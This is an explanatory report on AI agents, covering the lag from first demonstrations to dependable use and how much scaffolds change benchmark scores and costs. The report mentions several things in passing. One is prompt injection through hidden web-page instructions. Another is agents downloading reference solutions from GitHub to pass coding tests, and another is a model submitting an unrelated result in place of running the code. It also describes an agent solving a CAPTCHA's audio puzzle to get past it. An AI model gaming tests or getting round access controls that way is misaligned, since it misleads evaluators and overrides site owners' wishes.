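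Auto-GPT itself did not have the same success. According to a copy of its documentation on Hugging Face, the original version is no longer actively maintained. There is therefore no date of dependable use with which to calculate its lag.

### From Code Interpreter to Claude Code

Coding agents started almost as early. ChatGPT's Code Interpreter let the model write a Python program, run it in an isolated environment and read the output, which is the same basic loop that later coding agents use. Willison first used it in early 2023, and OpenAI offered it more widely that July. But Willison recalls that throughout 2024 everybody was talking about agents and there were "few to no examples" of any that worked.

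Claude Code is an example of what it took to turn a language model into an agent. Anthropic released it in February 2025 as a secondary item in its announcement of a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It combined that model with the developer's own files, a command line and the same kind of loop. Apart from the model, these parts had been around for decades or were easy to write.

People were kept from leaving a coding agent to work alone because the models made mistakes that the developer had to find and fix. An agent on somebody's own computer could also delete their files, or leak their passwords if hidden instructions in a web page took it over. Most coding agents therefore asked for permission before almost every action, which was safer but kept the developer at the keyboard. Willison writes that using one with the permission requests turned off feels like using "a completely different product".

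OpenAI and Anthropic tackled these problems separately. Both spent most of 2025 training their models on tasks with automatic checks, such as code that has to pass a test, and paid particular attention to how the models performed inside their own scaffolds. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) dates the result to November 2025, when coding agents went from "often-work to mostly-work".

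To reduce the danger to users' computers, the companies began running the agent on their own servers. OpenAI launched a cloud version of its coding agent, Codex, in May 2025. Anthropic followed in October, using an isolated environment it had released only a month earlier to let Claude create files. Developers could assign a task, leave, and review the proposed changes later.

Willison's date is one experienced programmer's opinion, and customers may have reached the same view sooner. By 2 December 2025 Anthropic was reporting $1 billion in annualised revenue from Claude Code, which the November models had hardly had time to generate. A range of February to November 2025 seems fair. That makes the lag 23 to 32 months from GPT-4, or zero to nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet if that was the first model good enough for the job.

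### Screens, errands and personal agents

WebGPT needed only a handful of text commands, but most software is designed for a user who looks at a screen and moves a mouse. To use that software in the same way, an agent needs a model that can read images, which ChatGPT gained in September 2023. By April 2024, *MMAC-Copilot* had reported that a team of cooperating agents could operate office, leisure and 3D programs. The team averaged 70% on the paper's own test, compared with 35% for an earlier agent called FRIDAY.

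In January 2025 OpenAI released a product of this kind, Operator, which could fill in forms and place orders through a web browser. It ran on a model that combined GPT-4o's vision with further training in reasoning, rather than on an ordinary chat model, so it used a component that did not exist when the first demonstrations appeared. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4, a general model with computer use built in. None of these releases shows when people stopped watching the screen while the agent worked, so the table gives no date for dependable use.

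Personal agents combine most of the earlier systems, and the first to become famous was again a small open-source project. Its developer made the first commit on 24 November 2025, under the name Warelay. The project was renamed several times, finally to OpenClaw, and less than three months later, in February 2026, Willison described it as "taking the world by storm". Some people in Silicon Valley were buying small Apple computers just to run such agents. These agents could hardly have used models this good any sooner, because the strongest ones had only come out in November 2025.

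Large companies took longer. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026, about ten months after the first OpenClaw code. It opened them to its $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in its first month and a half. These sign-ups are evidence of interest, but not of trust in the agent to buy things without supervision.

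### Chemistry and medicine

Agents also appeared quickly outside software. On 11 April 2023, four weeks after the release of GPT-4, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes posted a paper about the system they later called Coscientist. GPT-4 planned a chemical experiment, searched the web, looked up the laboratory's equipment manuals, and wrote the code to control a robot that measures out liquids. The system successfully ran two well-known types of reaction for joining carbon atoms.

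The model first used the wrong command for a device that heats and shakes the samples, then consulted the manual and corrected the code. People still had to move the sample plates by hand. The full paper, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, appeared in *Nature* in December 2023. It reports a demonstration by the system's own builders and gives no date by which the equipment could run without a chemist present.

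Microsoft built MAI-DxO by instructing an existing model to play a panel of doctors, in which one keeps a list of possible diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks for errors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described the system in June 2025, about 11 weeks after OpenAI released o3. Using o3, it correctly diagnosed 80% of a set of difficult published cases. o3 alone diagnosed 79%, so the panel's main benefit at this setting was cutting the cost of tests by about 70%. At its most expensive setting, the system diagnosed almost 86% of the cases.

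Microsoft published a larger study in *Science* in October 2026. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system was right in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. After 16 months, the evidence for the system was much better, but the cases were still simulated and the system had not yet been shown to work dependably on patients.

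### Has the lag become shorter since 2023?

The time to a first demonstration has probably shortened. The three lags that began before 2023 were about one month, under 11 months and 18 months. The six that began later were each at most seven months, and the middle of their range was between two and three months. There is also good reason to expect shorter lags, because OpenAI needed thousands of demonstrations to teach GPT-3 to use a browser, whereas Richards could explain Auto-GPT's tools to GPT-4 in the prompt.

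Nine cases is a small sample, though, and famous cases tend to be quick ones. GPT-3's users also took only a month in 2020, when they just had to change the text they typed. Builders may always have been fast when a combination required no new training.

It is harder to judge whether the lag to dependable use has shortened. The lag was about five years for web research and between two and three for coding agents, but both became dependable in 2025, so coding agents, which started later, would have the shorter lag even if nobody had become better at integration. Newer cases have a similar problem, since a system begun in November 2025 cannot have a lag of more than 13 months by December 2026.

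The shared finishing date suggests that the same component had been missing in each case. Willison thinks tools became useful when models could reason between actions, an ability that arrived with o1 in September 2024. Measured from then, coding agents took between 5 and 14 months to become dependable, and web research took about a year or less. These figures might be more accurate, but they depend on deciding in hindsight which component had been missing.

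One possible rule of thumb for forecasters is days or months to a first version and one to three years to a dependable one. The first half fits every case except WebGPT, if "months" can include almost a year. The second half fits coding agents, roughly fits the general agents that came after Auto-GPT, and fits step-by-step prompting on the looser reading. Web research took longer, conversation took less time with ChatGPT, and the remaining four cases have no end date. Coscientist's lag began in March 2023 and has passed three years.

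## How much can a new scaffold add to an unchanged model?

For recent models, replacing one well-made scaffold with another usually changes the score on a coding test by less than five percentage points. Replacing a scaffold that suits the model badly has changed scores by as much as 44 points. Giving a model its first tools can matter even more, since a model without a terminal cannot run a program. Published estimates vary widely mainly because researchers have measured all three changes and called each one the effect of the scaffold.

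### Gains measured in training compute

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten extra points on a translation test may be worth very different amounts. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains into a common unit, the compute (number of calculations) that goes into training a model. They studied post-training enhancements, meaning any technique that improves a model after its main training, and scaffolds are one type. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, takes four steps:

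1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute C, and measure its performance, p.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute plus the enhancement, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test without a calculator and 55% with one. If it would need five times as much training compute to score 55% without the calculator, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain on that test is 5.

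Davidson and colleagues' first real example is Toolformer, a version of the existing 6.7-billion-parameter model GPT-J that was trained a little further to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² calculations. The extra training covered about 262 million tokens. At roughly six calculations per parameter per token, that is about 10¹⁹ calculations, or a little under 0.1% of the original number.

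With its tools, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ calculations to train, so:

C′/C > (3.1 × 10²³) ÷ (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20

The twentyfold figure is a minimum because Toolformer did better than GPT-3, and a model without tools would have needed even more compute to match it. But the gain was limited to some tasks, whereas twenty times the training compute would have improved the model at nearly everything. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement even though it had a translator, so the gain there was a factor of about 1.

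| Enhancement | What it adds | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Five simple tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; 1 on translation | Unchanged |
| Few-shot prompting | Solved examples in the request | Over 26 on one set of language tests; about 2 on two others | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | Reasoning before the answer | About 9 on maths word problems | Up to 10 times |
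| LATS | An agent that tries several sequences of actions and reflects on failures | Over 10 on short programming problems | About 80 times |
| Verification | A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths word problems | About 200 times |
| InstructGPT | Training on instructions and human ratings | Over 3,900 on human preference; none on many language tests | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Any extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original training, but running the enhanced model was often expensive. LATS, for example, let GPT-3.5 outperform an ordinarily prompted GPT-4, but at about 80 times the computing cost per problem. Because such gains are cheap to develop and hard to predict, Davidson's team suggested leaving a safety margin when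 testing models for dangerous abilities.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers from papers by researchers who had good reason to pick tests that suited their technique. Toolformer and GPT-3 also come from different families of models, so some of the difference between them may have nothing to do with tools. In other comparisons, the larger model had been trained on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was and inflated the technique's estimated gain. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from chain of thought with newer models, it was much lower.

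The estimates that rely on extrapolation are even less reliable. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 after about ten times as much training compute. LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler agent. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, a 39-point gain is equivalent to using 10^(39/15), or about 400, times the compute. If a tenfold increase added 20 points, the gain would be equivalent to about 90 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues had only two data points for the gain per tenfold increase and call the compute estimate "very uncertain".

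The less that extra training improves a score, the larger the compute-equivalent gain becomes. The ratio has no meaning if no model of any size can do the task without tools, as is usual for agents. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for most scaffolds. They proposed comparing agent designs on the same test, as most researchers have since done.

### Hundredfold differences in cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard allows such comparisons because it runs many of its models in two scaffolds and records both accuracy and cost. One is usually a specialist scaffold designed for the test. The other is a generalist scaffold in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results for 18 models.

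In the strongest cases, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The price of a given level of AI performance falls an estimated tenfold each year, so the switch was equivalent to roughly two years of progress. The effects varied widely between models. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, changing the scaffold made some models both cheaper and more accurate and made others worse. Any two models had only a 58% chance of staying in the same order when the scaffold changed, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

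Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did, after accounting for cost and the choice of test, which together explained about 52%. They converted each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)) because points are harder to gain near the top of a scale. Going from 94% to 95% therefore counts almost five times as much as going from 50% to 51%.

Nearly all the comparisons use the generalist scaffold as their baseline, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, so any alternative looks impressive on a task that scaffold handles badly. The comparisons therefore don't show that scaffolds generally matter more than models. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialist scaffold and 34% in the generalist one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang,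 Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures as evidence of how much scaffolds matter, but they may mostly show that the generalist scaffold does badly on this test.

Its simplicity was probably not the problem. Guo and colleagues report that, with Claude Opus 4.5, a scaffold of about 100 lines scored 76.8% on the full test and a far more elaborate one scored 77.6%, a difference of four tasks out of 500.

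CORE-Bench Hard, the test behind the most striking cost differences, also has problems. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues found in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) that its 45 tasks contained 15 errors, and that an agent could pass 20 of the tasks by a shortcut. A scaffold that happened to steer models towards the shortcuts would have looked cheap and accurate.

### Large gaps on GAIA and CORE-Bench

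Leaderboards collect whatever combinations people have run, whereas an experiment can hold the model and tasks fixed while changing the scaffold. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, and planned three attempts at each question. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. The second uses the same model in three roles: a planner, an actor that uses the tools, and a rater that checks progress. The third has the model write a complete plan before it uses any tools.

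The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the 86 harder questions. It scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart. On the harder questions, Opus gained more than the smaller Claude models, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold.

The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software fault stopped. Most of these runs used the two planning scaffolds, and counting them as wrong answers cuts the gap to 14 points. The true effect may lie between the two figures, because the fault occurred when Claude fetched web pages, and questions that need many pages could be harder than average.

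The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Those two organised the work quite differently but improved Opus's results by almost the same amount, so the tools could account for much of the gap. The experiment cannot separate their effect from that of planning. Starace also ran every model with its built-in reasoning switched off, so a scaffold that prompts the model to plan may simply have restored reasoning that the model does in normal use.

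Nadgir and colleagues found a larger gap on CORE-Bench v1.1, their corrected version of the flawed test. In each of its 39 tasks, an agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper and has to get the code running and report a particular result.

| Model | The vendor's own scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% (Codex CLI) | 84.6% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 82.1% |
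| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 100% |

The reasoning settings differed in some of these runs, but GPT-5.4 had the same setting in both CORE-Agent and Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line scaffold. It solved 37 tasks in Codex CLI (95% confidence interval 83% to 99%) and 20 in CORE-Agent (36% to 66%), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so CORE-Agent isn't simply a bad scaffold.

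One task shows how the same scaffold could suit one model and not another. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. Opus 4.6 replaced the links and ran the code. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from a different experiment. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 ran the paper's code, worked out why it crashed and got the right answer.

GPT-5.4 also used a vision model to try to read answers from figures in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs, but in only 1% of its Codex CLI runs. Across all the models, this worked 93% of the time when the code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's deficit to these failed fallbacks. The model was able to do the tasks, but something in the scaffold led it to abandon the approach that worked.

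### Small gaps in coding tests and at METR

Other experiments have found little effect on accuracy. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. With the model fixed, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. Token use varied much more. With Qwen, it ranged from 28,142 tokens per solved task in Goose to 1,147,740 in OpenCode, about a 40-fold difference.

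A 40-fold difference in tokens is hard to believe, since OpenCode took only about 1.2 times as many turns. Goose's total works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, very little for an agent that normally sends the model its whole transcript at every step. Vats and Golev took Goose's total from a different kind of record, which did not separate input from output and may leave out repeated text that the other totals include. They consider the ratio robust but list differences in how tokens were counted among its likely causes.

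METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. People had often objected that these estimates must be too low because METR used its own simple scaffolds instead of commercial ones. In February 2026, METR therefore compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct with the same model in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe with GPT-5 in Codex. Triframe is a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and then vote on them.

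METR repeatedly resampled its results at random to check whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything Triframe was better, though not significantly. METR also raised Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million in case it had been running out, but the estimated time horizon barely changed.

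None of these experiments measured how much a score varies when the same set-up is run again. Language models give different answers on different runs, and earlier researchers had seen scores from ten runs of an identical set-up differ by as much as 6 points. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used such reruns as a baseline. They ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool.

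On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, rerunning the same model in the same scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs of Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of easier tasks, most differences between scaffolds were within 5 points.

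| Experiment | Scaffolds | Tasks | Largest gap with the model fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | ReAct and two planning scaffolds | 86 harder GAIA questions | 14 to 28 points |
| Nadgir and colleagues | Codex CLI, Claude Code, OpenCode, CORE-Agent | 39 scientific results to reproduce | 44 points |
| Vats and Golev | Goose, OpenCode, OpenHands | 50 command-line tasks | 8 points |
| METR | Claude Code, Codex, ReAct, Triframe | METR's task suite | No significant gap |
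| Liu and Han | Claude Code, OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent | 45 hard software faults | 14 points |
| Liu and Han | The same three | 445 easier software faults | 9 points |

### Why do the experiments disagree?

How much a scaffold appears to add depends a good deal on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by only 2.5 to 5 points. They argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model, but their design almost guaranteed that it would appear to. They picked the models because they ranked close together on a leaderboard, and they made the weakest scaffold deliberately poor, with wordy tool descriptions and no retries when a tool failed.

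A baseline can also be poor by accident. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one.

A scaffold that works well with one model can work poorly with another. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands scaffold and 19 in the PI scaffold. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, solving 38 tasks compared with 31 in OpenHands. Each combination had only one scored run per task, but Claude's gap of 17 tasks is too large for ordinary variation between runs to explain.

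PI does not stop a command that hangs, and in 34 runs the agent waited for a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra rarely needed the scaffold to stop its commands because it set its own time limits on most of them. Another model, Kimi K3, did need the scaffold to stop them. In one task, it started an image editor but left out the instruction to close it. In PI, Kimi waited until the 40-minute deadline and failed. In the openJiuwen scaffold, the same mistake produced a time-out message after five minutes. Kimi then found the missing instruction, checked the image and passed the task 11 minutes after starting.

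Liu and Han found a similar mismatch on their larger set of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode did not let the model continue when a reply exceeded the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Averaging over models hides these differences, and testing only one model can make its result look like a general rule.

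Even a company's own scaffold may not avoid these problems, although the company can train its model inside that scaffold. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of three benchmarks, but Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra.

How much a scaffold can add also depends on the task. An agent in a terminal can do almost anything with one tool, and most of its errors come back as text it can read, so a richer scaffold has little to add. Liu and Han removed the editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the command line in another. Both times, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hard tasks. GAIA questions may depend on a web page or an attached file, so the agent's tools are more likely to determine whether it can see the information it needs. Failures also do more damage in very long tasks, because one hung command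 can waste hours of work.

Small tests also make real differences hard to detect. Liu and Han calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Vats and Golev's experiment, with 50 tasks, therefore cannot rule out a moderate effect on accuracy. The largest gap they observed was 8 points, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from 0 to 18.

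Scaffolds often differ more in cost than in accuracy. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports little difference in accuracy between scaffolds on 100 tasks, but Claude Code and Codex often cost twice as much as basic ones because of their longer instructions and extra tools. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scored 60% in PI at $4.66 per task and 52% in DeepSeek's scaffold at $19.94. A user may care far more about the difference in cost than about a few points of accuracy, but it is weak evidence of what the model can do.

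The larger cost ratios are also hard to interpret, because companies charge much less for text that a model has recently processed. Using 40 times as many tokens therefore does not raise the bill 40-fold. Liu and Han priced each type of token separately and found that the most expensive scaffold cost at most about four times as much as the cheapest, with a difference of under 10% for two models. CORE-Agent does not reuse processed text at all, according to Nadgir and colleagues, which may contribute to the hundredfold gaps on the leaderboard. *Harness or Model?* (2026) recalculated all its cost figures after its software applied one scaffold's way of counting reused text to three different scaffolds.

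Finally, most of these experiments leave the agent to work alone, while people usually supervise Claude Code and Codex. METR noticed that GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work "if you want", although there was no user to reply. A scaffold that asks good questions, shows its progress and makes mistakes easy to undo could save a programmer hours without improving the agent's score on an automatic test. METR's result is good evidence that commercial scaffolds did not greatly extend what these two models could do without supervision, but it does not measure how much the scaffolds help a programmer who is supervising.

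### Repairs and new abilities

Many of the largest gains are repairs, which remove an obstacle that kept the model from doing something it could already do. A repair cannot raise the score above what the model would achieve in a scaffold without that obstacle. An added ability can, because it gives the model information, tools or a way of working that it did not have before. A headline comparison between a new scaffold and an old one does not distinguish the two kinds of gain.

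To tell them apart, a tester can also run the unchanged model in a plain scaffold that is known to work, with the same tools, and repeat each run several times. If the new scaffold beats the old one but not the plain one, the gain was a repair. GPT-5.4's gain on CORE-Bench can be read as mostly a repair. The model scored 95% in Codex CLI and 85% in OpenCode, a scaffold that OpenAI did not design. Most of the 44-point gap between Codex CLI and CORE-Agent therefore comes from CORE-Agent's problems with this model. At most about 10 points, which is only four tasks, could come from something Codex CLI adds beyond what OpenCode provides.

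Repairs can be simple. A time limit on commands would have given Kimi a chance to finish its image. Zhang and colleagues report that when the web company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. But repairs do not always fully work. Liu and Han raised the limit on reply length for Qwen in OpenCode and reran the tasks where the limit had caused trouble. The model passed 99 of 146 attempts, up from 86, an improvement that could be due to chance.

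Gains over a reasonable baseline are smaller. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the middle scaffold shortened long transcripts and retried failed commands. The fullest one also checked each step, detected when the agent was repeating itself and could return to an earlier state. These additions raised scores by 9 points for GLM-5.1, 5 for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for Kimi K2.6. They also cite a project that raised GPT-5.4's score on a set of command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0% by automatically searching for better scaffolds. Such a search can fit a scaffold to the test as well as make it better in general, so the gain on other work might be smaller.

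Most of the large gains in Davidson and colleagues' table are of another kind. LATS and verification use far more computing power on each problem, and a fair comparison would give the simpler system the same amount. Tools can extend a model much further because they let it do things that more reasoning alone could not achieve. GPT-4 could describe a chemical reaction without any scaffold, but it could not measure out a liquid until somebody connected it to a robot. On a test of laboratory work, its score would have risen from zero, and neither a difference in points nor a compute-equivalent gain would describe that change well.

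A new tool can also raise a score without adding the ability the test is supposed to measure. In Liu and Han's first runs, the agents could use the internet. In 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the real programmers' solution from the code-sharing site GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

Some gains come from telling the model to keep going, rather than from repairs or additions. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. In three different scaffolds, it stopped and asked the user to solve the puzzle. Two of the scaffolds ended the run there, with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically told the model to continue. After two such messages, the model installed a speech-recognition program, transcribed the audio version of the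 puzzle and finished the task. It could have done the same in the other two scaffolds, though the website's owner would presumably not have wanted it to in any of them.

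## Why can a system built from old parts start working all at once?

A job with many steps can go from usually failing to usually succeeding when each step becomes slightly more reliable. If an agent must complete n independent steps, each succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the job, then the agent finishes with probability pⁿ. Over 20 steps, an agent that gets 95% of steps right finishes 36% of its jobs, and one that gets 99% right finishes 82%.

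Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

With s at 50%, the answer is about 14 steps for the first agent and 69 for the second.

| Success per step | Jobs finished at 20 steps | Jobs finished at 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
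| 90% | 12% | Under 0.01% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 98% | 67% | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles the length of job an agent can manage. For a job of fixed length, each halving changes the success rate to its square root, so 6% rises to 25%, then 50%, then 71%. No single halving adds more than 25 percentage points, however long the job is. Users therefore see a sudden improvement only if errors fall very fast or if they haven't tried the system for a long time.

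Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons, measuring task length in minutes of skilled human work instead of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The tasks it completes 99% of the time are then about a seventieth as long as those it completes half the time.

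This suggests why dependable use comes so long after a first demonstration. A seventyfold increase in time horizon takes about six doublings. Time horizons were doubling every seven months when Ord wrote, so an agent that succeeded at a task 50% of the time would take nearly four years to reach 99%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would cut the wait to 22 months.

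### Catching mistakes

A scaffold can raise the success rate of an unchanged model by detecting and repairing failures. If the model completes each step with probability p and the scaffold repairs a share d of failed steps, the failure rate per step becomes (1 − p)(1 − d). With p = 0.95 and d = 0.8, that is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. The combination is as reliable as a model with p = 0.99 and no error correction, and it finishes 82% of 20-step jobs, while the model alone would finish 36%.

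The two kinds of improvement also multiply. Adding the same scaffold to the model with p = 0.99 cuts its failure rate to 0.002 per step. Together, they finish 96% of 20-step jobs, and their success rate falls to 50% only when jobs reach about 346 steps.

Repairing a failure requires detecting it and then getting the step right on the second try. If the scaffold detects a share c of failures and the model gets one more try with the same chance of success p, the share of failures repaired is d = c × p. To reach d = 0.8 with p = 0.95, the scaffold has to detect about 84% of failures. Auto-GPT, which judged its own output, had little protection against undetected failures.

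A programmer commenting on *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, a forum post from December 2025, described a case in which Claude Code planned a change that would update a user's program after it reconnected to a server, but left out a line when carrying out the plan. An automatic test caught the failure, but Claude's repair departed from the plan, and it found the real mistake only after the programmer told it to reread the plan.

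Programming is a favourable case, because compilers and tests catch many errors with little effort. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, based on expert interviews by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that the results of strategic decisions can take a long time to appear and are hard to trace to particular actions. It adds that models are often confidently wrong, so asking a model whether it has made a mistake may not help much. For strategic work like this, d could be close to zero however the scaffold is designed.

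### Do real errors follow the formula?

The formula assumes that steps are equally hard and that errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately easy task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

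Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, so the researchers edited the transcripts to see why. The more wrong answers they put into a model's own history, the more mistakes it made at turn 100. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, which may be part of why agents built on them did better on long tasks.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a steeper collapse in a test of nine models, most of them small or already old. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain, inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 links. At a constant failure rate per link, it would have succeeded 76% of the time (0.87²) with 16 links, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. Across all the long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from an error. Shortening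 the transcript, which builders often do to save money, made the decline steeper.

The length of a job can affect even its early steps. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The model got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a chain of 48. Most of the difference seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the request. An agent's p on short jobs may therefore overestimate its p on long ones.

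These tasks are artificial, and METR's results on more realistic tasks differ. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks models could do 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could do half the time. If the failure rate were constant, they would be about three times shorter. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up his earlier hypothesis and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

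Zhao disputes this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half the tasks have a 1% risk of failure at each step and half have a 20% risk. The average risk starts at 10.5%. After ten steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining tasks is about 3%, although no individual task's risk has changed. METR's data show signs of such a mixture. Zhao cites an analysis in which repeated runs of the same agent on the same task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

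This clustering makes retries less useful for correcting errors than the formula implies, because a model that fails a step for lack of some piece of knowledge will probably fail it again. But clustering can also help users, because an agent with a 50% success rate may succeed nearly always at some jobs and nearly never at others. A user who learns which jobs it does well can rely on it for those early.

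Ord reports that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of the length of task an agent can do with 99% reliability. The estimated wait of 22 months to four years is therefore very rough.

### One missing part

Sometimes one bad part keeps a system from working even though the other parts are good. Suppose a system needs five parts, four of which work 99% of the time and the fifth only 10%. The whole system works 0.99⁴ × 0.10, or 9.6%, of the time. Perfecting the four good parts would raise this only to 10%, while improving the fifth to 99% would raise it to 95%. The system would then seem to start working overnight, even though the other four parts had taken years of earlier work.

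AISI makes a similar argument about full automation. It identifies eight limitations of current systems, including poor reliability, difficulty learning on the job and a lack of original insight, and expects that AI will need advances on all of them to automate most cognitive work reliably. If so, solving seven might still leave full automation out of reach. But a person can often make up for what a system lacks by explaining the job or checking the result, which makes the system useful long before all eight limitations are solved. AISI itself expects many effects to emerge gradually. The argument is most convincing when nothing can substitute for the missing part, such as when an agent has no way to run code.

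Gradual improvement can also look sudden if it takes a system past the point where using it saves time. Suppose a programmer can do a job by hand in 60 minutes. Giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes, but a failure adds 40 minutes to clean up the agent's work and 60 to do the job by hand. If the agent succeeds with probability s, the average time is 20 + 100(1 − s) minutes. Using the agent wastes ten minutes per job at s = 50%, breaks even at 60% and saves ten minutes at 70%. For a 20-step job, going from 50% to 70% means raising success per step from 96.6% to 98.2%. With that improvement, a sensible programmer would go from never using the agent to using it for every such job.

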